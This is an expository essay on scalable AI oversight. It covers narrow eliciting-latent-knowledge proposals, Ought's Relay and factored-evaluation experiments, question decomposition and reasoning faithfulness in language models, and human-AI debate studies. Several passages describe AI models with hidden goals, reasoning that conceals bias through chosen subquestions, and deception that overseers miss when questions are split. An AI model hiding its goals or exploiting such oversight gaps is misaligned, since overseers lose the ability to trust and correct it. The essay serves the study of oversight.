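In an appendix on "narrow" elicitation, Christiano and colleagues ask a reporter to answer only questions that already mean something to people and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases, and it may attribute events beyond human understanding to chance.

The translation has to be right about why things look fine. If a camera shows happy people, the usual explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture or at lifelike automata, or tiny computers might be controlling some of the people's neurons. The overseer needs to know whether the usual explanation holds, but not the details of what happened instead.

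Two examples from the appendix show what a narrow reporter has to reveal. A man picks a random number and says "seven" because tiny machines influenced one of his neurons. "Chance" is an acceptable explanation, since nobody had a better one in mind. Someone then asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but the answer comes from a machine that has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things. Explaining this answer by what he learned at school would be plainly false. A narrow reporter must therefore reveal the fake state in the table, but it may miss the bias state if the machines only influence choices that already looked random.

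Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough because people can postpone the hard questions. In their proposal, a person considers possible versions of themselves a day from now, uses the reporter to check which have eaten and which have come to harm, and chooses one to trust with the next decision. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The AI then picks its present action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the result.

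This is a decomposition over time. Nobody has to judge the distant future today, because each person compares only what is close to them, in concepts they have had time to learn. But small errors could add up. If each daily choice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake that nobody later corrected, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be under 3%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. They also assume that an AI can keep people safe while it gathers resources for them, and that people are content to wait for answers.

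### Judging the machines by their consequences

Christiano relies on the same idea when he explains why the tiny machines no longer worry him as much. He tentatively argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. If people stay safe and keep thinking well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide for themselves whether they were really in control. Until then, the AI should keep people's options open.

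The machines could spoil this by interfering with people's thinking, but they would have to change something that human concepts can describe. Christiano imagines machines that slightly bias apparently random events in the brain so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. People could recognise the interference without knowing how it worked if they learned that a long series of supposedly random events all favoured paperclips.

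The harm might take decades to appear, while the AI looks only a few weeks ahead. Christiano replies that an AI able to cause such harm on purpose, or to prevent it, must do some long-term reasoning, and people can ask for the results of that reasoning in ordinary words. If computers built from tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must still understand something of what they will cause.

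Christiano and colleagues also propose a way to detect manipulation that nobody can recognise by looking at it. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, this person devotes their life to making paperclips, though nothing along the way looked wrong. They could have watched many other advertisements instead, and beforehand they had no strong preference among them. If almost all the other versions of this person think a world full of paperclips would be bad, there is reason to suspect that the one who disagrees was manipulated.

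This suggests some new leaf questions for the tiny machines:

- Would people be alive, fed and free to talk to one another?
- Would they want to keep the machines after learning what they do?
- Would they reach the same view in other futures that looked just as good at the start?

These questions may let people distinguish the bias state from the idle one. A person watching a single decision can't tell the two apart, but the difference could show up in where people's choices lead over the years, or in how those choices compare across possible futures. If Christiano is right, leaf questions in familiar terms could settle the root question without anyone understanding the machines.

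### Late, corrupted or missing consequences

The argument helps only if people learn of the consequences while they can still act on them. Christiano's reply about long-term reasoning works best when some AI intends the harm, and less well for side effects. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, but chemists didn't warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Everyone could have understood the danger, which included more skin cancer, but for decades nobody was reasoning about it. An AI might foresee much more than those chemists did, but it can't report an effect that it hasn't worked out. Some mistakes also can't be reversed, even by a later and wiser person.

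A more serious difficulty is that the argument relies on people's later judgement, which the machines might corrupt. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow elicitation can't distinguish ordinary noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The remaining option is to compare possible futures, which requires the AI to report what would have happened if it or an adversary had acted differently. They expect that this comparison may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

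The comparison can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly go mad in any atmosphere that differs much from the one they are used to. Sanity would then be the exception across all possible atmospheres. They would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions like those in which people evolved. But a person can also reach an unusual conclusion because of an unusually good argument, and someone has to decide whether that person was manipulated or persuaded. This is a value judgement that closely resembles the original question about control.

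Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that nothing matters except through consequences that people can understand. But the machines themselves might be able to suffer. Christiano and colleagues recognise that people may need new concepts to judge whether an alien form of life matters morally, and would leave such questions to wiser successors. That is reasonable if the successors acquire the concepts and the delay does little harm. If the machines do suffer, though, they suffer throughout the delay, and a correct judgment would come too late to spare them. And if a distinction that matters cannot be detected in human terms, even patient successors would have no reason to ask about it.

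## What happened when people saw only part of a question?

Even if every leaf question about the tiny machines used familiar words, most people answering would see one question and little of the rest. In 2018 Ought began testing whether people can solve problems this way, with volunteers who worked on programming puzzles and later on claims about film reviews. The volunteers already had the concepts they needed, so the main obstacle was that nobody had enough time, or saw enough of the text, to understand the whole problem.

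### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers took part in an experiment called Relay. Each had ten minutes to work on a mathematical puzzle, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and code. A chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the puzzle website could confirm. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) presents Relay as a short exploratory project. Ought's main app, Mosaic, made people work in a tree of questions, and the team wanted to see which strategies people would invent without that structure.

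The programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought estimated that one of them working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Some chains probably stopped before a single programmer would have finished, since the average time spent was only 72 minutes per puzzle and 15 of the puzzles never got past a fifth player. Ought warned that it had made no proper comparison with solo work, and that players might develop better strategies with practice. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one programmer working alone.

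The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on a puzzle about numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits a number had used, but one line marked the first digit as unused. A program with this fault would miss 9876543210, for example, because the 9 appears only at the front. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the last of them finished, and Ought thinks it probably contributed to the chain's failure. The line could have been corrected in seconds, but finding it meant understanding both the puzzle and a lot of other people's code, which was difficult in ten minutes. So people may need to understand much of the whole to find a mistake in one small part.

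One player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. Work went better when someone had set aside a task that made sense by itself. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that without understanding the rest. Some players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and a few spent their turns tidying up instead of solving.

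Another participant, however, reported that progress rarely built up, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Such chains counted as successes, but they were no evidence that people can solve problems in pieces.

### One step of an argument per judge

In 2019 Ought switched from having people split up a task to having them split up the checking of an expert's work. In one design, a judge who could read only 650 characters asked up to six questions of two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead. A different judge then used the same procedure to decide which expert's answer to each question to believe.

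*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in 2020, used fixed arguments instead. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the main claim and short quotations supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

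These judges saw one step each and never the review, whereas judges in a debate usually see the entire exchange. Some assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. Others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Each step had at least four judges, and the analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgements.

Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree looks valid. This makes it hard for a false claim to pass, but it also rejects many true ones. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

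The experiment compared trees of three depths. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| Depth | What each judge saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations for and against it | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims | 69% | 91% | 42% |

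The perfect precision at depth 0 is based on only two accepted claims. At depth 2, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is better than guessing, but rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time.

Even these figures overstate how well the method worked, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. They had to decide which judgement to use for each step, such as the median or the most sceptical, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. For each depth, they picked the combination that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, this meant rejecting a claim if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step gave that step less than a 23% chance. When they used the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 60%, recall to 25% and accuracy to 55%.

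The results were so sensitive to the settings because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most of the false claims more likely true than false. Ought says its results don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, and the experts who wrote the trees were employees who knew the experiment's purpose.

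### Why the judges went wrong

Ought reviewed the mistakes at one intermediate setting and found nine false claims that had passed and twelve true ones that had failed. In eight of the nine false claims, judges hadn't noticed that evidence was missing. The claim in one tree was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the tree connected the excitement to the politics, and the second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations.

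Other claims passed because a quotation meant something different out of context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on phrases calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one had finished college. A reader of the full review would have given the claim less than a 10% chance of being true, while a reader of the quotation alone would have given it more than 60%. The evidence against the claim was scattered over thousands of characters, but a rebuttal had room for only 200.

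The most common problem among the rejected true claims was indirect evidence. One paragraph in a review describes Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The reviewer clearly likes the film, but this comes across only from the paragraph as a whole, because no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality.

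If each judge saw one sentence of the review and had to say whether it praised the film, every judge could correctly answer "not really". Counting their answers would then lead to the conclusion that the reviewer didn't praise the film. That root answer would be wrong even though every leaf answer was right, so the breakdown would fail the second requirement, that the parts together settle the whole.

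This example is limited evidence, because anyone could have judged the paragraph correctly after half a minute with it, and Ought expected larger trees to cope with such cases. A better subquestion might also have helped, such as whether the reviewer takes Ruth's troubles seriously, but somebody has to read the paragraph to think of that question. Similarly, a person in the tiny machines' world might accept each small intervention but object to all of them together, if anyone showed them the whole pattern.

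Ought planned to test deeper trees and longer texts. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, a forum post that announced the results, found nothing more recent and asked whether these results were the last. The next item in Ought's own list of outputs is a 2022 tutorial on writing programs that combine calls to language models.

### When each person holds a different clue

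Social psychologists had studied groups with scattered information long before this. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only if people share facts that they alone hold. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know of the same two strengths of the first candidate, and each knows of a different strength of the second. Each person knows more strengths of the first candidate, so all three vote for that candidate. If they pooled their facts, they would see that the second candidate has three strengths and the first has two.

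*Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments, which found that groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups of AI agents have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the task so that no agent can identify the right option from its own information. In tests of 15 models on such tasks, the agents often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them to find the right one. Larger models weren't reliably better at pooling their information.

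A tree of questions can avoid the hiring panel's mistake if the people answering its leaf questions are asked for facts ("What do you know about each candidate?") instead of verdicts ("Which candidate is better?"). The person combining the answers can then see all five strengths. This doesn't help with the paragraph about Ruth, because a list of her troubles wouldn't show what the reviewer thinks of the film.

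### When language models split the question

Language models made decomposition much easier to test. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it wrote out each step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures fell to 17% and 2%, since a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. On multiple-choice word problems, where guessing would get 20% right, writing out the steps made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the hard part was turning the story into a calculation, which the worked examples didn't explain.

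The best-known test of decomposition in language models concerned trust as well as accuracy. Models often write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be what actually led to the answer. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model really got there. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three methods on 1,200 questions:

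- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step in one go.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers them, also in one go.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes subquestions, and fresh copies answer them without seeing the original question.

For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one copy finds that The Shins formed in 1996, another finds that Paramore formed in 2004, and the model compares the dates.

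The researchers inserted a mistake into a model's written reasoning to see whether the model's answer changed, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning. They also measured how far accuracy dropped when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
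| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers of the three methods. Writing subquestions wasn't enough to protect the model from the user's suggestion. Hiding the suggestion from the copies that answered the subquestions helped, but those copies also lost useful context, and some subquestions made no sense without it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model on four sets of questions, and weren't sure whether the trade-off would remain if a model were trained to decompose questions.

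Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) re-tested factored decomposition on newer models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* and found smaller benefits. They used 100 questions designed to provoke social stereotypes. On their main measure, factored decomposition made three models slightly more faithful, for example from 0.73 to 0.78, but the margins of error overlapped. On a second measure, one model got worse.

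They also point out that the model reads the entire question before it chooses the subquestions, so a hidden bias can affect which ones it asks. Suppose the model is biased toward women for nursing jobs. It could ask about compassion when the woman is the more compassionate candidate and about experience when she is the more experienced one. Each copy of the model would answer its subquestion honestly, and gender would never appear in the reasoning.

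### What newer models gain from splitting

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) finds that splitting a problem into parts consistently beat answering it in one attempt. But it notes that much of the work on decomposition predates models that reason at length before answering, and describes the use of decomposition with newer models as an open area of research.

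Splitting can still work very well when every step is clear. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each step to a separate call of a language model. At one mistake in every 10,000 steps, the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would be far less than one in a billion billion. The system therefore corrects errors at every step and discards answers whose form suggests that something went wrong. This works because the steps are small and the designers know them in advance, whereas nobody has a list of steps for finding out whether people remain in control of their lives.

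Strong models also do worse when given too much at once. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports tests on science questions that each model had answered correctly three times out of three. When the researchers put ten of these questions into one prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models answer both halves of a two-part question correctly but still get the whole question wrong.

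*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) splits a long list of grading criteria among several AI judges but lets each of them read the full submission. On attempts to replicate research papers, these judges' agreement with experts was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.60 for a single judge who applied all the criteria. Relay players had the full puzzle but too little time to study the work on it, and the film judges had only fragments of the text. Neither experiment tested judges who could read everything and had just one thing to decide. Dividing a value question this way might work better, although a human would have to be able to read all the material.

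*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) identifies a kind of task that could not be split. On four of its five tasks, small models did about as well as much larger ones once the researchers had split the work. The fifth task was to name an unlabelled shape from a description of its features. Small models scored between 67% and 89% on it, and only the strongest models got everything right. The scores are multiples of one ninth, so the test was probably very small. Still, the result fits the worry about unfamiliar ontologies, since splitting a task helps people use the labels they have but may not help them find a label for something new.

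### Later experiments with people

Two large studies in 2026 tested decomposition with human participants again, this time with an AI splitting the questions. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a small model, GPT-5-mini, divided each question into about nine subtasks, sent the ones it was least sure of to people, and then combined all the answers. The researchers used this method on 191 questions about which the model had little confidence.

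Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on questions about long texts than it was for people working unaided, and 10 points higher on factual questions that people could look up. It was about 42 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only about 15 of the 191 questions came from GPQA, and none of the participants were recruited for their expertise.

On three sets of questions about deception, the method made no difference. Participants had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of the subtasks was about whether the AI was deceiving anyone, so people could answer them all correctly without learning anything about that. Deception often shows in how the parts of a conversation relate to each other, which a list of topics leaves out.

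In the second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Majority answers were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with subtasks. But on questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The share of AI agents' unsafe plans that people recognised also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

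Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the subtasks caused the difference. One likely reason for the difference is that the model had already filled in most of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. On a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks. Overall accuracy can therefore improve while people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes, the skill that matters most for oversight.

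### Is one unsplittable problem enough?

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, thought Relay's failure was predictable and made his case in an essay he described as deliberately one-sided. He accepts that some problems split well, as production lines show. But he argues that making an AI safe involves a vast number of subproblems, and that a method that relies on splitting all of them fails if there is even one that people can't split without missing something crucial. He thinks such subproblems are common, because companies run into them all the time.

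One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the deal should achieve but relies on the lawyer to know what each clause does. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a much better contract than the two could produce together. Businesses have for centuries had good financial reasons to close this gap, but he sees no general solution. The overseer of the tiny machines is in the owner's position, with an AI in place of the lawyer.

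An engineer who shares his doubts described similar problems in technical design. He said ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and someone told only about the laser would never suggest it.

Defenders of decomposition reply that the experiments were far too small. Ought's trees had at most two levels, a tiny fraction of an HCH tree. Before anyone played Relay, one defender guessed that a hard puzzle might need 1,500 players, and he later said he would have been much more optimistic if players had been given 30 minutes each. Ought also chose difficult tests so that successes would support a case for safety. Failing them is weak evidence about what a much larger tree could do.

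That is a fair reply to anyone who treats Relay as a refutation. But it also means hardly any affordable experiment would count strongly against the method, so its supporters need other evidence that large trees work. Wentworth adds that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he sees no reason to expect the trend to reverse at sizes nobody has observed.

Training is another difference between Ought's volunteers and an AI tree. The volunteers had little practice at splitting problems. Every member of an AI tree could be a copy of one model, so developers could teach an elaborate way of working together just once, whereas an organisation has to teach each new employee. Wentworth finds this argument persuasive, but says that if the method depends on such training, researchers should already be testing the method with trained teams of people.

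The defenders' other main reply is that organisations fail partly because their members want different things. Departments compete for money, and employees take credit for each other's work. Economic theories trace many inefficiencies to such conflicts, and copies of one well-meaning person should have fewer conflicts. Wentworth answers that he has worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

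A member of a shared house gave a similar example from early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but lacked information about each other's lives, so they spent hours every week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Then they agreed that people could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The arguments mostly stopped, because nobody had to work out how much an outing mattered to someone else. A tree with unlimited free labour could perhaps collect such information despite the time it takes.

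Wentworth also worries that someone far down a large tree might ignore their subquestion and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If people pass on whatever they find most compelling, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if everyone were honest. Value questions seem especially vulnerable, since a moving appeal is hard to check.

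The 41 Relay players all wanted to solve the same puzzle, and the film judges had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so conflicting interests can't explain those failures, but small trees and lack of practice still might.

The single unsplittable subproblem in Wentworth's main argument would do less harm if people could tell when they had met it. An overseer who learned that nobody could split a question about the tiny machines could refuse the plan or give the question to someone with more time. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model split the deception questions into sensible subtasks, people answered some, and the model combined the results into an ordinary-looking answer, with nothing to indicate that the question that mattered was missing.

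## Can people answer the parts reliably, even with AI help?

Even a tree that contains every question that matters will fail if people answer the leaf questions wrongly. Some leaves in the tiny-machines tree look easy. Anyone can watch a trial and report whether the machines stopped when ordered to. It is much harder to say whether people approve of a change in their own thinking once they know its cause, because someone has to decide how much of the cause they need to know and how much weight to give the approval of a person whose thinking has already changed.

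### Small questions without clear criteria

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan, proposed by several AI researchers, to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. At the end of that research, someone has to estimate how likely the next model is to be pursuing a hidden goal.

They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it doesn't. A fuzzy task can still be easy. Few people could define what a bus looks like, but almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because then neither a rule nor a human rating shows which answers are correct.

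Splitting a task of this kind tends to produce more tasks of the same kind. For example, one subquestion behind the estimate about the next model might be how much weight to give an experiment on a smaller model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Experts could read everything about the experiment and still disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the original proposals for debate and amplification assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They think decomposition is still useful as long as people find each subtask easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true in safety research.

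Even if each part is easier than the whole question, people may not answer the parts reliably enough. Suppose people would answer a question correctly 60% of the time if they considered it whole. The question is then split into five parts, each of which people answer correctly 85% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all five are. If the errors are independent, the final answer is right 44% of the time. People would have to get each part right about 90% of the time to match their original 60%.

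Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to do worse at checking AI work than at checking each other's. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some arguments may rely on concepts people lack, which may leave them unable to find the errors at all. Scientists usually correct their shared misjudgements. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and later Einstein's theory led them to drop the idea. But an overseer who wrongly approves a dangerous AI may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

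### Nine judges with the same blind spot

One way to make a leaf answer more reliable is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose nine judges answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly five are right is

126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 17%,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five judges out of nine. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives about 90%, so the vote is much more reliable than any one judge.

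If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and always err on the same questions, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, so it is no more accurate than a single judge.

Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose all nine judges share a misconception that makes them wrong on one question in five, and on the other questions each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

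| How the errors fall | One judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 90% |
| Together on a fifth of the questions, otherwise independently | 70% | 80% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |

In the middle case, even a million judges could not do better than 80%. If people are wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy. When each of nine independent judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

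Shared errors also make agreement misleading. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and nine judges who are each right 70% of the time all say "yes". If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. If their errors always coincide, the odds are 7 to 3. An overseer who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will be almost certain of an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong.

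The same thing can happen with answers to different questions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model has no hidden goal. Together they look reassuring, but if they all assume the same wrong theory of why AI models behave as they do, they may all fail. Answers can also be linked because copies of one AI model share their training, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field share methods. Some of these links are hard to spot because they don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict another, but knowing any two determines the third.

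Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. An AI could pick out a few key papers for people to weigh, but people would have to trust its choice. In the tiny-machines tree, several leaf answers might depend on the AI's account of the trials. If that account is false, those answers could all be wrong in the same direction.

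### One adviser or two

Several recent experiments tested whether AI help makes individual judgements more accurate. Two compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assigned, whether or not it is true.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Each session had three rounds, in which participants could question either one or two copies of GPT-4o that had access to relevant sources. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

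In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics in science and technology. Their five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements on the topic, saw AI arguments about them and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of at most 100 words.

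| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with a single adviser gave up right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones. In the 140 sessions where the person started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% ended with the person still right. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was smaller, at under 5 percentage points, and could be due to chance.

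The larger gain in the second experiment is less impressive because the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give and ended less than 8 points above it. Debate may have corrected false beliefs more than it helped people reliably recognise true statements. When Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, 58% answered correctly, which is also too close to 50% to rule out chance. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so confidence was a useful signal, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

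Carro and colleagues also tested panels by combining the votes of people who had read a debate. Panel accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and to 65% when confident people's votes were given more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Panels of AI judges did worse, in ways consistent with judges sharing errors. The researchers instructed some judges on each panel to hold a true belief and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion made the copies conform. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges that used different models and played different characters, raising their accuracy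 from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't show whether the models or the characters caused the improvement.

### When the judge stops checking

Models that imitate people would have to answer most of the leaf questions in a very large tree, so the accuracy of AI judges matters. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

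*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems and to puzzles that require working out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Developers could use the weaker model's verdicts as rewards when training the stronger model.

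The critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Most importantly, these judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Having two models defend solutions instead of one didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems. Nearly all of the gain from the critic came from its first message.

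In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B. It had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

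Someone judging computer code can test an objection by working through an example on which the program is said to fail. There may be no similar test for the objection that people in the tiny machines' world have become too dependent. Elasky and colleagues hope debate could turn vague judgements into smaller claims that are easier to check, but they haven't tested this.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

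Human judges help an overseer most when they notice the AI's mistakes. In addition to their experiment with subtasks, in which the question about deception got lost, Xu and colleagues measured how often people notice such mistakes. They had 420 people answer a full set of 1,886 questions without special assistance. On the test questions used to compare people with the AI, people were right and the AI was wrong only 8.9% of the time. A program that chose between the human and AI answers based on confidence was right 69.3% of the time, hardly better than the AI alone at 68.9%. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

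They also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions the AI had little confidence about, people's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. Most of the improvement was on questions the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. On questions the AI got wrong, it rose from 19% to 25%, which could be due to chance, and people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

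The follow-up by Shi and colleagues found more room for people to help. On 12.7% of questions, people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. The researchers also measured how strongly two judges' errors were associated, from 0 (no association) to 1 (they always fail on the same questions). The association was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People's judgements were therefore valuable partly because their errors overlapped less with a model's.

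Assistance seemed to reduce this advantage. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people who saw three answers suggested by Sonnet were right 21% of the time, compared with 37% for people without help. Accuracy fell by about as much with subtasks. Sometimes Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was lower on its list. People didn't know the ranking, but on a set of questions about deception, those who picked an answer from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between human and AI answers, and on average the result was slightly worse than always using the better of the two.

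### Where the right answers came from

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the right answers, and this limits what the experiments can show about value questions.

| Experiment | What people or models judged | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 121 claims about COVID-19 | Experts who checked journal articles |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 pairs of statements about science and technology | The researchers, without a check by outside experts |
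| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and grid puzzles | Test cases and hidden solutions |
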